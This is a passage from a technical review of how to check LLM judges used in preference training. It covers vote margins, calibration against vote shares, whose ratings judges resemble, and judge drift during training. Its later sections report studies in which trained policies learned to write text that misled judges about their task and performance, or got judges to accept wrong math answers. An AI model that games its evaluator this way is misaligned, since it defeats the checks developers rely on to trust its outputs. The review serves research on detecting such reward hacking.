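A small group of voters is even less likely to identify a Condorcet winner correctly, because several votes must all give the right result. If the true winner has 55 per cent support against each of three rivals, and a different group of five people votes on each pair, it wins all three votes only 21 per cent of the time. On the other prompts, the check uses the wrong response as the winner or finds no winner.

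### Prompts without a winner

A prompt drops out of the check if no candidate beats all the others. Liu, Long and colleagues studied how often this happens when a fixed number of people each rank a growing number of responses. They used the Luce model, in which every response has a positive weight. A person chooses their favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then chooses their next favourite from the rest in the same way, and so on down the list. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the chance that n responses include a Condorcet winner shrinks roughly in proportion to

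n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where m is the number of people and ⌈m/2⌉ is half that number, rounded up. The exponent is −1/2 for three people and −2/3 for five. On a long list of responses, quadrupling the length would therefore roughly halve the chance of a winner with three raters, and cut it by about 60 per cent with five. The chance tends to zero even if one response has a much larger weight than the rest. It also does so if some people, fewer than half, have arbitrary preferences that the Luce model doesn't describe.

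Liu, Long and colleagues conclude that Nash learning will usually preserve a variety of answers, because a Condorcet winner will seldom exist. In the Luce model, the chance that a random person prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the combined weight of the two. The response with the largest weight would therefore win every pairwise vote if the whole population took part. It stops being the Condorcet winner among the raters because only a few people vote while the number of responses grows. If a developer checking a judge adds candidate responses without adding raters, more prompts will drop out of the check for lack of a labelled winner, even when the population has one.

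For three responses, Liu, Long and colleagues also estimated how often a whole population would lack a Condorcet winner. They sampled random mixes of the six possible rankings and found that about 6 per cent produced a cycle. This assumes every mix is equally likely, which may not be true of real populations. Neither result comes from people's votes on a language model's responses, so the actual share of prompts without a winner still has to be measured.

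How often a prompt has no Condorcet winner also depends on how the developer collects the labels. Suppose people rank four responses completely at random. If the same five people rank all four, there is no Condorcet winner about 14 per cent of the time. If a new group of five votes on each pair, there is none half the time, because no individual's ranking links the results for different pairs. Having the same people compare all the responses to a prompt therefore leaves many more prompts usable, though each person has more to read.

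The prompts that drop out tend to have narrow majorities, so accuracy on the remaining ones probably overstates how well the judge does across all the prompts used in training. The policy still answers the dropped prompts during training, and the judge still labels those answers. At a minimum, the developer should report how many prompts dropped out.

A broader version of the check can recover some of them. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, any list of responses divides into ordered groups. Each group is either a single response or a cycle, and a majority prefers every response in a higher group to every response in a lower one. The Nash equilibrium uses only responses from the top group. If three of eight candidates form the top group, the developer can check whether the judge prefers each of the three to each of the other five, which makes 15 pairs. If it does,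 the judge's equilibrium will also use only those three, but the check doesn't test whether it gives each of them the right probability.

### Vote margins

The check treats a win by 51 to 49 and a win by 99 to 1 alike. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, and three judges prefer A with probabilities of 0.51, 0.6 and 0.99. If the developer takes the response with the higher probability as each judge's choice, all three have perfect accuracy. But if the developer draws training labels at random from those probabilities, the judges produce different policies. When the frozen copy gives the two responses equally often, Online IPO at τ = 0.1 leads to policies that answer A 52, 73 and 99 per cent of the time, respectively.

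If the judge instead gives a fixed verdict, the margin disappears before training starts. A developer who wants the policy to reflect margins has to compare the judge's probabilities with people's vote shares. This requires enough raters per pair to estimate the shares. With five raters, the shares can only vary in steps of 20 percentage points.

A perfect score therefore shows only that the judge picks the right winner on prompts that have one. That is enough if the developer wants the policy to give the majority's answer and uses a training method that finds Condorcet winners, but not if the goal is distributional pluralism.

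### Whether a judge can replace a person

Raw accuracy is hard to interpret when even a perfect judge would score 59 per cent on some pairs, so it helps to know how well a person would do. Alternative annotator tests compare an LLM with individual raters and do not depend on the majority label being correct.

The two earlier tests date from 2025. ALT-TEST leaves out each rater in turn, then compares how well that rater and the LLM agree with the rest. The Statistical Turing Test replaces all of one rater's labels with the LLM's and checks that agreement within the panel stays about the same. Both tests require the same people to label every item. Preference datasets rarely meet this requirement, because they often rely on many people who each label a few pairs.

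Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed that requirement. Their test works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and draw three human labels for each.
2. Make a mixed panel by replacing one of the three labels with the LLM's.
3. Measure agreement in the human panel, R_h, and in the mixed panel, R_m, from 0 (chance) to 1.
4. Calculate R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h). The last term allows the LLM to increase disagreement by up to 10 per cent.
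5. Repeat this 300 times. The LLM passes if the result is above zero in about 95 per cent of the repeats.

On MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between text responses, human agreement was 0.28, so the permitted loss was about 0.07. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.33, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lowered it to 0.12, a loss of 0.16.

Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated raters, for whom they knew the correct labels. With 200 items, LLMs that were more accurate than the humans passed 98 per cent of the time, and less accurate ones passed less than 5 per cent of the time. At the same rate of false passes, the test accepted more of the accurate LLMs than either earlier test. They then applied it to 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of LLM and dataset with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning,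 and in 95 when each used its best prompting method. Results depended more on the dataset than on the model, so passing on one kind of task is weak evidence about another. Every judge passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set about persuasion.

About 100 items were often enough, so the test requires little annotation. But when human agreement was below 0.1, even an LLM that answered at random sometimes passed, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that level.

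For pairwise preferences, these limits correspond to vote splits. If a share p of people prefers the more popular response in every pair, and that response appears equally often in each position, expected agreement is (2p − 1)². An agreement of 0.2 then corresponds to a 72–28 split and 0.1 to a 66–34 split. At 55–45, agreement is only 0.01, so the test has almost no agreement to measure on the most contested pairs. On a mixed set of prompts, a judge could pass mainly because of the prompts on which most people agree.

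Passing the check also supports only a more limited use of the judge than is usual in training. On pairs where people split 55–45, a randomly chosen person agrees with the majority 55 per cent of the time, so a judge that does the same is as good as a typical rater. One such rater does little harm in a panel. But if a judge that always gives the same verdict on a pair supplies every label, the policy learns the minority's choice wherever the judge picks the wrong response. Omar and colleagues tested replacing only one label in three.

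Agreement can also be too high. In 49 of the 71 passes, the mixed panel agreed more than the human panel. Higher agreement helps if the developer wants a cleaner majority label, but it hides some of the disagreement if the labels should show how people divide. Omar and colleagues propose a stricter version of the test, in which an LLM fails if it raises agreement too much. They leave comparing the spread of an LLM's labels on an item with the spread of people's labels for future work.

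None of these tests can detect an error that the judge shares with its human raters. If everyone on the panel comes from the same narrow group, a judge with that group's preferences will pass. If the panel is mixed, a judge can pass by agreeing with the larger groups in it. On the DICES safety ratings, four LLMs passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters, but only one passed in every demographic group.

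## Checking whom the judge agrees with

A judge can agree well with pooled raters and poorly with one group, because overall agreement is an average weighted by group size. Suppose a judge matches 90 per cent of the choices made by a group with 80 per cent of the population, and 50 per cent of those made by everyone else. Its overall agreement is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 per cent, although it does no better than chance for the smaller group. With the same overall figure, agreement with the smaller group could be anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent. Accuracy on labelled Condorcet winners has a similar weakness, since the larger group usually decides which response wins.

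A fuller check reports agreement for each group, compares the judge's probabilities with vote shares, and gives separate results for contested pairs.

### Agreement by group

Figures for small groups are less precise. If a developer collects 1,000 labels in proportion to the population, only 200 come from the smaller group, and its 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points, compared with about 2 points for the larger group's 90 per cent. It therefore makes sense to recruit extra people from small groups and correct for their overrepresentation when calculating the overall figure.

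How bad a low agreement score is also depends on the highest score the judge could get. If the smaller group splits 55–45 on every pair, a judge that gives one verdict per pair can score at most 55 per cent, so 50 per cent is close to the maximum. If the group usually splits 90–10, 50 per cent is a serious failure.

Equal agreement with every group isn't the right target either, at least under a majority standard. For the five colour voters, a judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with blue's three supporters on all three pairs and with red's two supporters on only one. A judge that ranks red first, blue second and green last agrees with both groups on two pairs out of three, but it gets the winner wrong. So a gap between groups is not in itself evidence of misrepresentation, and the developer has to compare it with the gap a perfect judge would have on the same pairs.

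The most informative pairs are those on which the groups' majorities differ. Suppose two groups' majorities agree on 80 pairs out of 100. A judge that always sides with the larger group matches the smaller group's majority on 80 per cent of all pairs, which looks respectable, but on none of the 20 disputed pairs. Another judge might side with each group on ten of the disputed pairs and match each majority on 90 per cent of all pairs.

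Even on disputed pairs, the larger group's choice isn't always the one most of the population prefers. In the 55–45 example, the larger group's choice, B, won only narrowly. If 90 per cent of the smaller group had preferred A, instead of 70, A would have had 57 per cent support overall.

### Pairwise calibration

When the aim is distributional pluralism, the judge's probabilities should match people's vote shares. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, turn this into a formal condition. They use an ensemble of k reward functions, each of which scores responses in its own way and has a weight α_j, with the weights adding up to one. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, the ensemble's predicted vote share for y₁ is the total weight of the functions that score y₁ higher:

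p̂(x, y₁, y₂) = Σ α_j × 1[r_j(x, y₁) > r_j(x, y₂)].

The indicator 1[…] equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. If p*(x, y₁, y₂) is the true share of people who prefer y₁, the ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated when

E[(p̂ − p*)²] ≤ ε,

where E averages over prompts and over pairs of responses from a base policy. At ε = 0.01, the typical error is about ten percentage points.

For the five colour voters, two reward functions are enough for perfect calibration: one that ranks red, green, blue, with a weight of 0.4, and one that ranks blue, red, green, with a weight of 0.6. A single function that matches the majority on every pair has an average squared error of 0.107, because it predicts 100 per cent support for blue on two pairs where the true share is 60 per cent.

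Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard (unless P = NP), even with one prompt and exact vote shares. This is because an efficient method would also determine whether any population of people with consistent rankings could have produced a given set of shares, which is hard in general. Approximate calibration needs far fewer functions than there are people in the population. If we draw k members of the population at random and use their preferences as the ensemble, the squared error on any pair averages p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). So 25 functions are enough for ε = 0.01, however large the population.

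Another theorem covers outliers, which are reward functions that disagree with people much more often than the best single function does. It limits their total weight and the damage from removing them, but the limits are loose when people disagree with each other a lot. In the Reddit summarisation data described below, even the best single function would disagree with about 16 per cent of votes. If an outlier must disagree at least five times as often, it has to disagree with more than 80 per cent of votes, and the theorem still allows such outliers to have a quarter of the total weight. A developer might also hesitate to remove outliers, since they may represent a real minority.

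The last theorem shows that calibration on enough sampled pairs carries over to new ones, apart from a constant error caused by having few raters per pair. If a pair divides people 60–40 and four of them vote, even a judge that predicts the split perfectly has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.06 against their votes. The developer can correct for this with at least two votes per pair. When n people vote and a share p of them choose A, subtracting p(1 − p)/(n − 1) from the squared error removes the noise on average.

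### How well small ensembles do

Halpern and colleagues built ensembles by training one reward model to match the vote shares, training the next on the remaining error, and then refitting the weights. They did this eight times on each of four datasets, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The benchmark was the lowest error any single function could achieve by always picking the majority's choice. Ensembles of two to four models beat it on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

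That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds, because always predicting a 50–50 split would also beat it on any dataset where the average majority is below 75 per cent. The last column of the table gives the benchmark's squared error minus the squared error from always predicting 50 per cent, so a positive figure means the 50–50 prediction does better.

| Dataset | Raters per pair | Average majority | Benchmark's error minus 50–50 error |
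|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4.0 | 63% | +0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 | 74% | +0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 10 | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 7.6 | 84% | −0.09 |

The Reddit result is the most convincing, because an ensemble has to learn something about the votes to beat the benchmark there. But the Reddit dataset is also the smallest, with 3,217 pairs. PersonalLLM's labels come from models' scores, so success on it doesn't show that an ensemble matches people.

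A judge with low average error can still get the majority wrong. The judge that changed a 48 per cent share to 54 has a squared error of only 0.0036 on that pair, but it reverses the result. Calibration can't detect Wu and Bodhwani's reversed groups either, because it uses only overall vote shares. Halpern and colleagues leave out annotators' identities on purpose.

### Whether a judge's uncertainty tracks disagreement

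An ordinary LLM judge also produces probabilities, but without special training they may not be close to vote shares. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether judges are less certain about pairs on which people disagree. On 961 comparisons from MT-Bench with several human votes each, they correlated the spread of the judge's probabilities with the spread of the votes. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation was 0.19 to 0.27, depending on the prompt. For a small Llama model, it was 0.14 to 0.24 when the model scored the responses and about zero when it picked one.

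These relationships are weak, but they probably look weaker than they are because the comparisons averaged about 2.6 human votes each, which gives only a rough idea of how divided people were. On HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found no correlation, along with severe position bias. On HelpSteer2's ratings of single responses, GPT-4o's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.36 with disagreement about correctness but almost none with disagreement about complexity or verbosity.

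Asking the judge to reason first makes its probabilities a worse estimate of how human votes split. When GPT-4o picked the better of two MT-Bench responses, written reasoning cut the average standard deviation of its verdicts from 0.114 to 0.012, because the reasoning had usually settled on one response before the verdict. On comparisons where the human votes were unanimous, reasoning raised accuracy slightly, from 85.9 to 87.3 per cent. But it also raised the squared error against average human votes from 0.101 to 0.136. A developer who chose a prompt by accuracy would have picked the one that matched vote shares less well.

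The lowest squared error, 0.087, came from GPT-4o when it chose, without reasoning, among five options ranging from one response being much better to the other being much better. The answer format can therefore improve a judge's match with average votes, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether it would improve a trained policy. On MT-Bench, using the judge's full probability distribution matched the distribution of people's votes little better than using a single best guess. Judges' probabilities contain some information about disagreement, but far too little to replace vote shares.

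### Whose ratings unprompted judges resemble

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared ratings from 23 open-weight judges with ratings from people whose gender, age, race and education were known. The judges came from five model families and had between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. Twelve were instruction-tuned (trained to follow instructions after pretraining) and eleven were base models (pretrained only). Each judge rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of workplace emails on five-point scales. The human data consisted of 43,402 ratings that 971 people gave to 7,210 texts.

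The comparison uses whole distributions of ratings because averages can hide differences. Four men rated one comment about abortion laws 2, 2, 3 and 3 for offensiveness, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups averaged 2.5, but the women were much more divided. The similarity score depends on how much of the judge's probability would have to move along the scale, and how far, to match the group's distribution. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the judge's probability is all at one end of the scale and the group's ratings are all at the other.

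With no demographic information in the prompt, the judges were closest to White and college-educated annotators. The average gap in similarity between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. A gap of 0.047 is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the judge's probability by one point on the scale. All the base models were closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. The paper is inconsistent about whether this was true of all the instruction-tuned models or only most of them. The judges were almost equally close to men and women. Base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

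Some of the racial gap is probably an artefact of small samples. When only one or two people from a group rated a text, their ratings form a jagged distribution that is hard for any judge to match. Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of annotators, and the gaps shrank, but the order of the groups stayed the same for instruction-tuned models and most base models. These judges do seem to have a default perspective, though it is weaker than it first appeared.

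### Whom demographic prompts help

One possible remedy is to tell the judge which group to represent. Occhipinti and colleagues added profiles with one or two characteristics to the prompt and measured whether the judge's ratings moved closer to those of the named group. Profiles helped ten of the eleven base models. Of the twelve instruction-tuned models, they helped five, made no difference to two and hurt five. The results for instruction-tuned models are the relevant ones because developers normally use those models as judges.

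The average effect on instruction-tuned models was close to zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Similarity improved for White people, men, and people with high-school or college education. It fell for Asian people, women, people with graduate degrees, and Black people, who had the largest drop, at 0.033. The losses were largest on offensiveness, at 0.035 for Asian people and for women, 0.074 for Black people, and 0.087 for Black women. On politeness, no minority profile made the match worse. The paper describes the pattern as benefiting majority groups and harming minorities, a description that fits the results for race better than those for education.

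The table shows why offensiveness was a problem. The middle column gives the difference between each group's average rating and the overall human average, and the last column gives the effect of the profile on instruction-tuned judges. Both are percentages of the full scale.

| Group | Actual difference | Effect of the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| Black | +5.2 | +8.0 |
| Asian | −0.3 | +1.0 |
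| Men | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Women | +0.3 | +3.9 |

The women in the data found the comments about as offensive as everyone else did, but the judges rated the comments as more offensive when told to answer as a woman. The profile for Black annotators moved ratings in the right direction but overshot by about half. Overshooting alone can't explain the worse match, because a judge that started at the overall human average would have ended 2.8 points from the Black annotators' average instead of 5.2. The judges' ratings were probably too high before the profile was added, so any increase took them further away.

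The rest of the data fit this explanation. Across judges and profiles, the more a profile raised offensiveness ratings, the more similarity fell (correlation −0.93). On politeness, the judges began well below the human average, and profiles that raised their ratings tended to improve the match. But only five of the eleven profiles moved ratings in the direction the group actually differed, so much of the apparent success came from correcting the judges' generally low ratings, which had nothing to do with the group.

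Larger judges were no easier to steer with demographic profiles. Among instruction-tuned models, size correlated with overall similarity to people's ratings (0.85), but across all 23 judges it had almost no correlation with how much a profile helped. A developer who moves to a larger judge can therefore expect better agreement on average, but not more benefit from demographic prompts.

### Two cultures and the same images

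In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give the clearest case of two human pools that disagree. They tested multimodal judges, which take images as well as text, on 626 AI-generated images of food, fashion and architecture, half showing American subjects and half mainland Chinese ones. Five annotators from each country answered a question about each image on a five-point scale.

Agreement within each pool was high, at 0.86 for the American annotators and 0.74 for the Chinese, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1. Between the pools, the average ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and typically differed by 1.77 points. Both pools recognised which culture an image belonged to, so they disagreed about how good or suitable the images were, not about what they showed. Ordinary validation might average the two pools. If Americans give an image a 2 and Chinese annotators give it a 4, a judge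 that answers 3 matches the average exactly but is one point away from each pool's rating.

The six judges, three from American developers and three from Chinese ones, included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. The table gives the average distance between the judges' ratings and those of each pool.

| Subject of the image | From American annotators | From Chinese annotators |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
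| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

On Chinese images, the judges were much closer to the Chinese annotators, regardless of who had developed the judges. This was partly because the judges were lenient and seldom gave a 1 or a 2, even to the 213 images that the American annotators rated that low. The Chinese annotators rated most of the contested images higher than the Americans did, so a lenient judge's ratings would be closer to theirs even if they didn't reflect Chinese taste. Lee and colleagues warn that which group the judges agree with more depends on the images, which they chose partly to divide the two groups.

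Telling a judge to answer as an American or a Chinese person helped, but not enough. For American ratings of Chinese images, the best combination of judge and prompt was still off by 1.26 points, compared with 0.59 for American ratings of American images. Showing the judge five example ratings from one pool made the results slightly worse, by about the same amount whichever pool the examples came from. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting agreement with each pool separately, which seems right. But ten annotators who know both cultures well can't represent two countries, so the result shows that such gaps can occur but not how common they are.

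### From ratings to preference labels

Neither *LLM-as-a-Demographic* nor *Jury Duty* asked judges to compare two responses or trained a policy on the judges' ratings. This limits what their results imply for training, because some rating errors cancel out in a comparison. If telling a judge to answer as a woman raises all its offensiveness ratings by the same amount, its choice between any two responses stays the same. So profiles may harm pairwise labels less than they harm ratings, but the gains on politeness may also disappear.

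Leniency should also matter less in comparisons, since a judge that never gives less than a 3 can still put responses in the right order. Correlations are more relevant here because they don't depend on how lenient a judge is overall. In *Jury Duty*, all six judges' ratings correlated more strongly with the Chinese annotators' ratings than with the Americans'. This suggests that the judges' lean toward the Chinese annotators would affect at least some comparisons as well.

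The evidence that unprompted judges resemble White, college-educated annotators is harder to apply to pairwise comparisons. The similarity score combines the general level of the ratings with the differences between texts, and only the differences affect which text the judge prefers. A direct test would take pairwise labels from people in known groups, as in PRISM or Community Alignment, and calculate how often the judge agrees with each group on the pairs where the groups disagree. Ideally, the responses would come from the policy being trained.

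### Whether the right groups differ

If a developer wants to combine a judge's simulated groups, the differences between those groups also have to be right. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, measure this with language models' simulated answers to the World Values Survey. They divided respondents from five countries into as many as 687 groups by country, year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. For each question, they calculate three scores between 0 and 1:

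- Accuracy is one minus the average distance between a group's real and simulated answers.
- Adaptability compares the typical distance between two groups in the simulated answers with the distance in the real ones. Half as much variation and twice as much both score 0.5.
- Structure is the rank correlation between the real and simulated distances for all pairs of groups, with negative values counted as zero. It is high when the groups that are alike in the survey are also alike in the simulation.

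The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a model that fails completely on one gets zero overall. Da Silva and colleagues separately report how well a model matches the average answer, because a model can get the average right while giving every group the same answer.

The researchers tested 164 combinations of model, question and method of getting answers. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and versions that the researchers had fine-tuned on German or Mexican survey answers. Median accuracy was 0.83, but giving every group the overall average answer would have been at least as accurate in 157 of the 164 combinations. Median structure was only 0.06. Fine-tuning on Mexican answers brought models 0.038 closer to the Mexican average, but the overall score for groups within Mexico fell by 0.010.

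Most models made the groups too similar. Models that had not been fine-tuned made them too different in nine cases, but structure exceeded 0.1 in only one of those. The models' outputs varied with the demographic details in the prompt but didn't reproduce which groups really resemble one another.

These numbers come from survey answers about happiness, politics, religion and trust, so they don't transfer directly to preference labels, but the method does with some care. With only two options, the distance between two groups is the difference between their vote shares. An ordinary judge that gives one verdict for everyone would score zero for adaptability, which is fine if the developer only needs the overall share. The scores matter for a judge that simulates groups, especially if the developer plans to reweight those groups.

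On contested pairs, a judge can score highly and still get the majorities backwards. Suppose 45, 50 and 55 per cent of three groups prefer response A, and a judge predicts 55, 50 and 45. It scores perfectly on adaptability and structure because the distances between the groups are unchanged. Its accuracy is 0.93 and its overall score is 0.98, even though it predicts the wrong majority in the first and third groups. A developer therefore has to check the direction of each group's preference as well as the distances between groups.

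## What happens to judge errors as training goes on

Developers usually check a judge on responses collected before training. By the end of training, the policy writes different responses, and the judge may be less accurate on them. One reason is that training makes the policy produce more of whatever the judge overrates, so a rare error becomes common. Another is that the policy's responses move outside the range on which the developer tested the judge. The result is judge drift, a change in a judge's accuracy even though the judge itself stays the same.

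### How a rare error becomes a common one

Suppose one response in a thousand has a feature, such as false confidence, that the judge likes and most people dislike. When only one response in a pair has it, the judge picks that response 90 per cent of the time. On all other pairs, the judge agrees with the majority 90 per cent of the time. At the start of training, only 0.2 per cent of pairs have exactly one response with the feature, so the judge agrees with the majority on 89.8 per cent of pairs overall. A check on 300 pairs would more likely than not include none of these mixed pairs.

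Online IPO raises the log-odds that a response has the feature by (0.9 − 0.5)/τ. At τ = 0.1, the share of responses with the feature grows from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent. At τ = 0.01, almost every response has it.

The judge's accuracy on the policy's own pairs falls and then recovers. When half the responses have the feature, half of all pairs are mixed, and accuracy drops to 50 per cent. Once every response has it, no pairs are mixed and accuracy can return to 90 per cent. A developer who tested the judge only on the final policy's pairs might find nothing wrong. The developer would have to compare current responses with earlier ones to see the error.

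*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed in which researchers plant known biases in a judge and study how they trigger exploitation during training. Nobody knows an ordinary judge's biases in advance, so researchers need another standard to compare the judge with.

### A larger model as the gold standard

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as a "gold-standard" judge. It labelled the training data for a set of smaller judges and later scored the policies trained with those judges. The smaller judges were therefore trained to reproduce the same preferences that the final evaluation used.

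The training data came from Tulu 3, an open post-training project whose preference data cover many types of instruction. The researchers took 100,000 items, which gave about 164,000 examples after filtering, and had the gold-standard judge score each response from 0 to 9. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Non-reasoning judges gave only a score, while reasoning judges wrote out their thinking before scoring. The reasoning judges were trained to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning, then trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to that judge's scores.

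Each judge then trained policies that started from three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B). Training used about 117,000 other Tulu 3 prompts and ran for up to 1,200 steps. During training, both the training judge and the gold-standard judge scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from the training judge, but their scores from the gold-standard judge peaked and then fell steeply. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

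When the training judge was a reasoning model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, its scores again rose almost to the maximum, but this time the gold-standard scores rose too. The gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

An ordinary check before training would not have predicted this difference. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold standard on existing responses (0 is chance, 100 is complete agreement) and its policies' scores at the end of training.

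| Judge | Agreement before training | Final gold-standard scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given criteria written by the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | High |

Policies scored low when trained with the judge that had the highest agreement and high when trained with the one that had the lowest. Judges that imitated shorter reasoning, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982, generally trained policies that the gold-standard judge rated lower.

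The high scores did not mean the responses were good, however. When Liu, Yu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy, they found that it had learned to write text aimed at the judge that misled it about the task and how well the response had done it. The gold-standard judge gave these outputs high marks even after the researchers rewrote its prompt to warn against such text. The policy probably discovered this strategy when its scores suddenly improved late in training.

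The strategy also worked on a judge that played no part in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard's second version, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6 and Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so GPT-4.1 isn't a fully independent judge. The two Qwen policies did not do as well on this benchmark, so the result also depends on the policy.

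A smaller experiment with pairwise judges showed the same pattern. The non-reasoning judge matched the gold standard on 90.0 per cent of existing pairs and the reasoning judge on 94.8 per cent. Only training with the reasoning judge produced a policy with high gold-standard scores, and that policy had again learned to exploit judges.

If a training judge and a stronger model increasingly disagree about a policy, something has gone wrong. If they continue to agree, the policy may be good, or it may have learned to exploit an error they share. Here, the researchers had to read the outputs to find out which.

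### True answers as the gold standard

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics problems with known answers, so their solutions could be checked against an answer key, which a policy cannot mislead. The judge was given a problem and a proposed solution but not the correct answer, and the reward depended on how likely the judge rated the solution to be correct. The table shows results, in percentages, for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy on held-out problems over 150 training steps.

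| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, start / end | Answers that were correct, start / end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 / 58 | 33 / 33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 / 88 | 33 / 30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57 / 91 | 33 / 25 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59 / 94 | 33 / 21 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68 / 100 | 33 / 9 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 62 / 100 | 33 / 2 |

Every judge accepted more answers at the end of training than at the start, although none of the policies had become more accurate. Even the best-performing judge, Qwen2.5-7B, went from accepting 16 per cent of wrong answers at the start to 47 per cent late in training. A developer who relied on the first figure would have underestimated the later error rate by two-thirds.

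The judges do not fully explain the lack of improvement, because the same policy also made no detectable gain when Wang trained it on the true answers. But the larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 percentage points when trained on true answers and made no detectable gain with any judge.

A judge's accuracy before training only roughly predicted how badly training would exploit it. Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to be exploited less (correlation −0.69). But Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B were almost equally good at this on the smaller policy's answers before training, and late in training Qwen accepted 86 per cent of that policy's wrong answers while Llama accepted 76 per cent.

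### Unfamiliar responses without selection

In those experiments, selection and drift happen together. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) isolated drift by testing judges on responses from models that had never trained against them. The researchers divided nine models into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger group. For each question, they paired a correct and an incorrect response from the same model. They trained each of three judges with three methods and counted a verdict as right only if the judge chose the correct response in both presentation orders.

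On difficult mathematics questions, all nine judges trained on the weaker models' responses did worse on the stronger models' responses, losing 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points (3.6 on average). The cause seems to be that the stronger responses were unfamiliar, not that they were harder to judge. In eight of nine cases, judges trained on the stronger responses did better on them than on the weaker ones. Retraining on the stronger responses improved accuracy on them by an average of 4.1 points.

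Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training, by as much as 10 points. A developer who checks a judge on the prompts that trained it will therefore overestimate its accuracy on new ones.

A loss of a few points is much smaller than the changes Wang observed, which suggests that selection increases judge error more than drift alone does. The comparison is loose, because the judges and tasks differ, and two groups of finished models only approximate one policy at two stages of training. The labels are also verifiable answers, and people's preferences between two acceptable responses might transfer better or worse.

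### Cycles in the judge's verdicts

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires reference labels, but a developer can measure its consistency from its verdicts alone. *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which covers the same project as *Voting with the Graph*, proposes the conflict detection rate. This is the percentage of prompts for which the judge's pairwise verdicts contain at least one cycle. On a benchmark with four responses per prompt, the rate averaged 4.9 per cent across judges and reached 6.7 per cent for the worst. Choosing every winner by coin toss would give a rate of 62.5 per cent.

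A low conflict rate isn't evidence of a good judge, since a judge that always picked the longer response would never produce a conflict. Ties also lower the rate. The most accurate of the four judge prompts compared earlier allowed fewer ties and had a conflict rate of 6.7 per cent, while the least accurate had a rate of 2.3 per cent. The rate also rises with the number of responses, so rates are comparable only between groups of the same size.

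To remove cycles during training, the researchers process each group of responses as follows:

1. Compare every pair, and draw an arrow from the winner to the loser. Draw nothing for a tie.
2. Delete the smallest set of arrows that leaves no cycle. With ten responses or fewer, the program can search every possibility.
3. Give each response its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, then convert these scores into rewards relative to the group's average.

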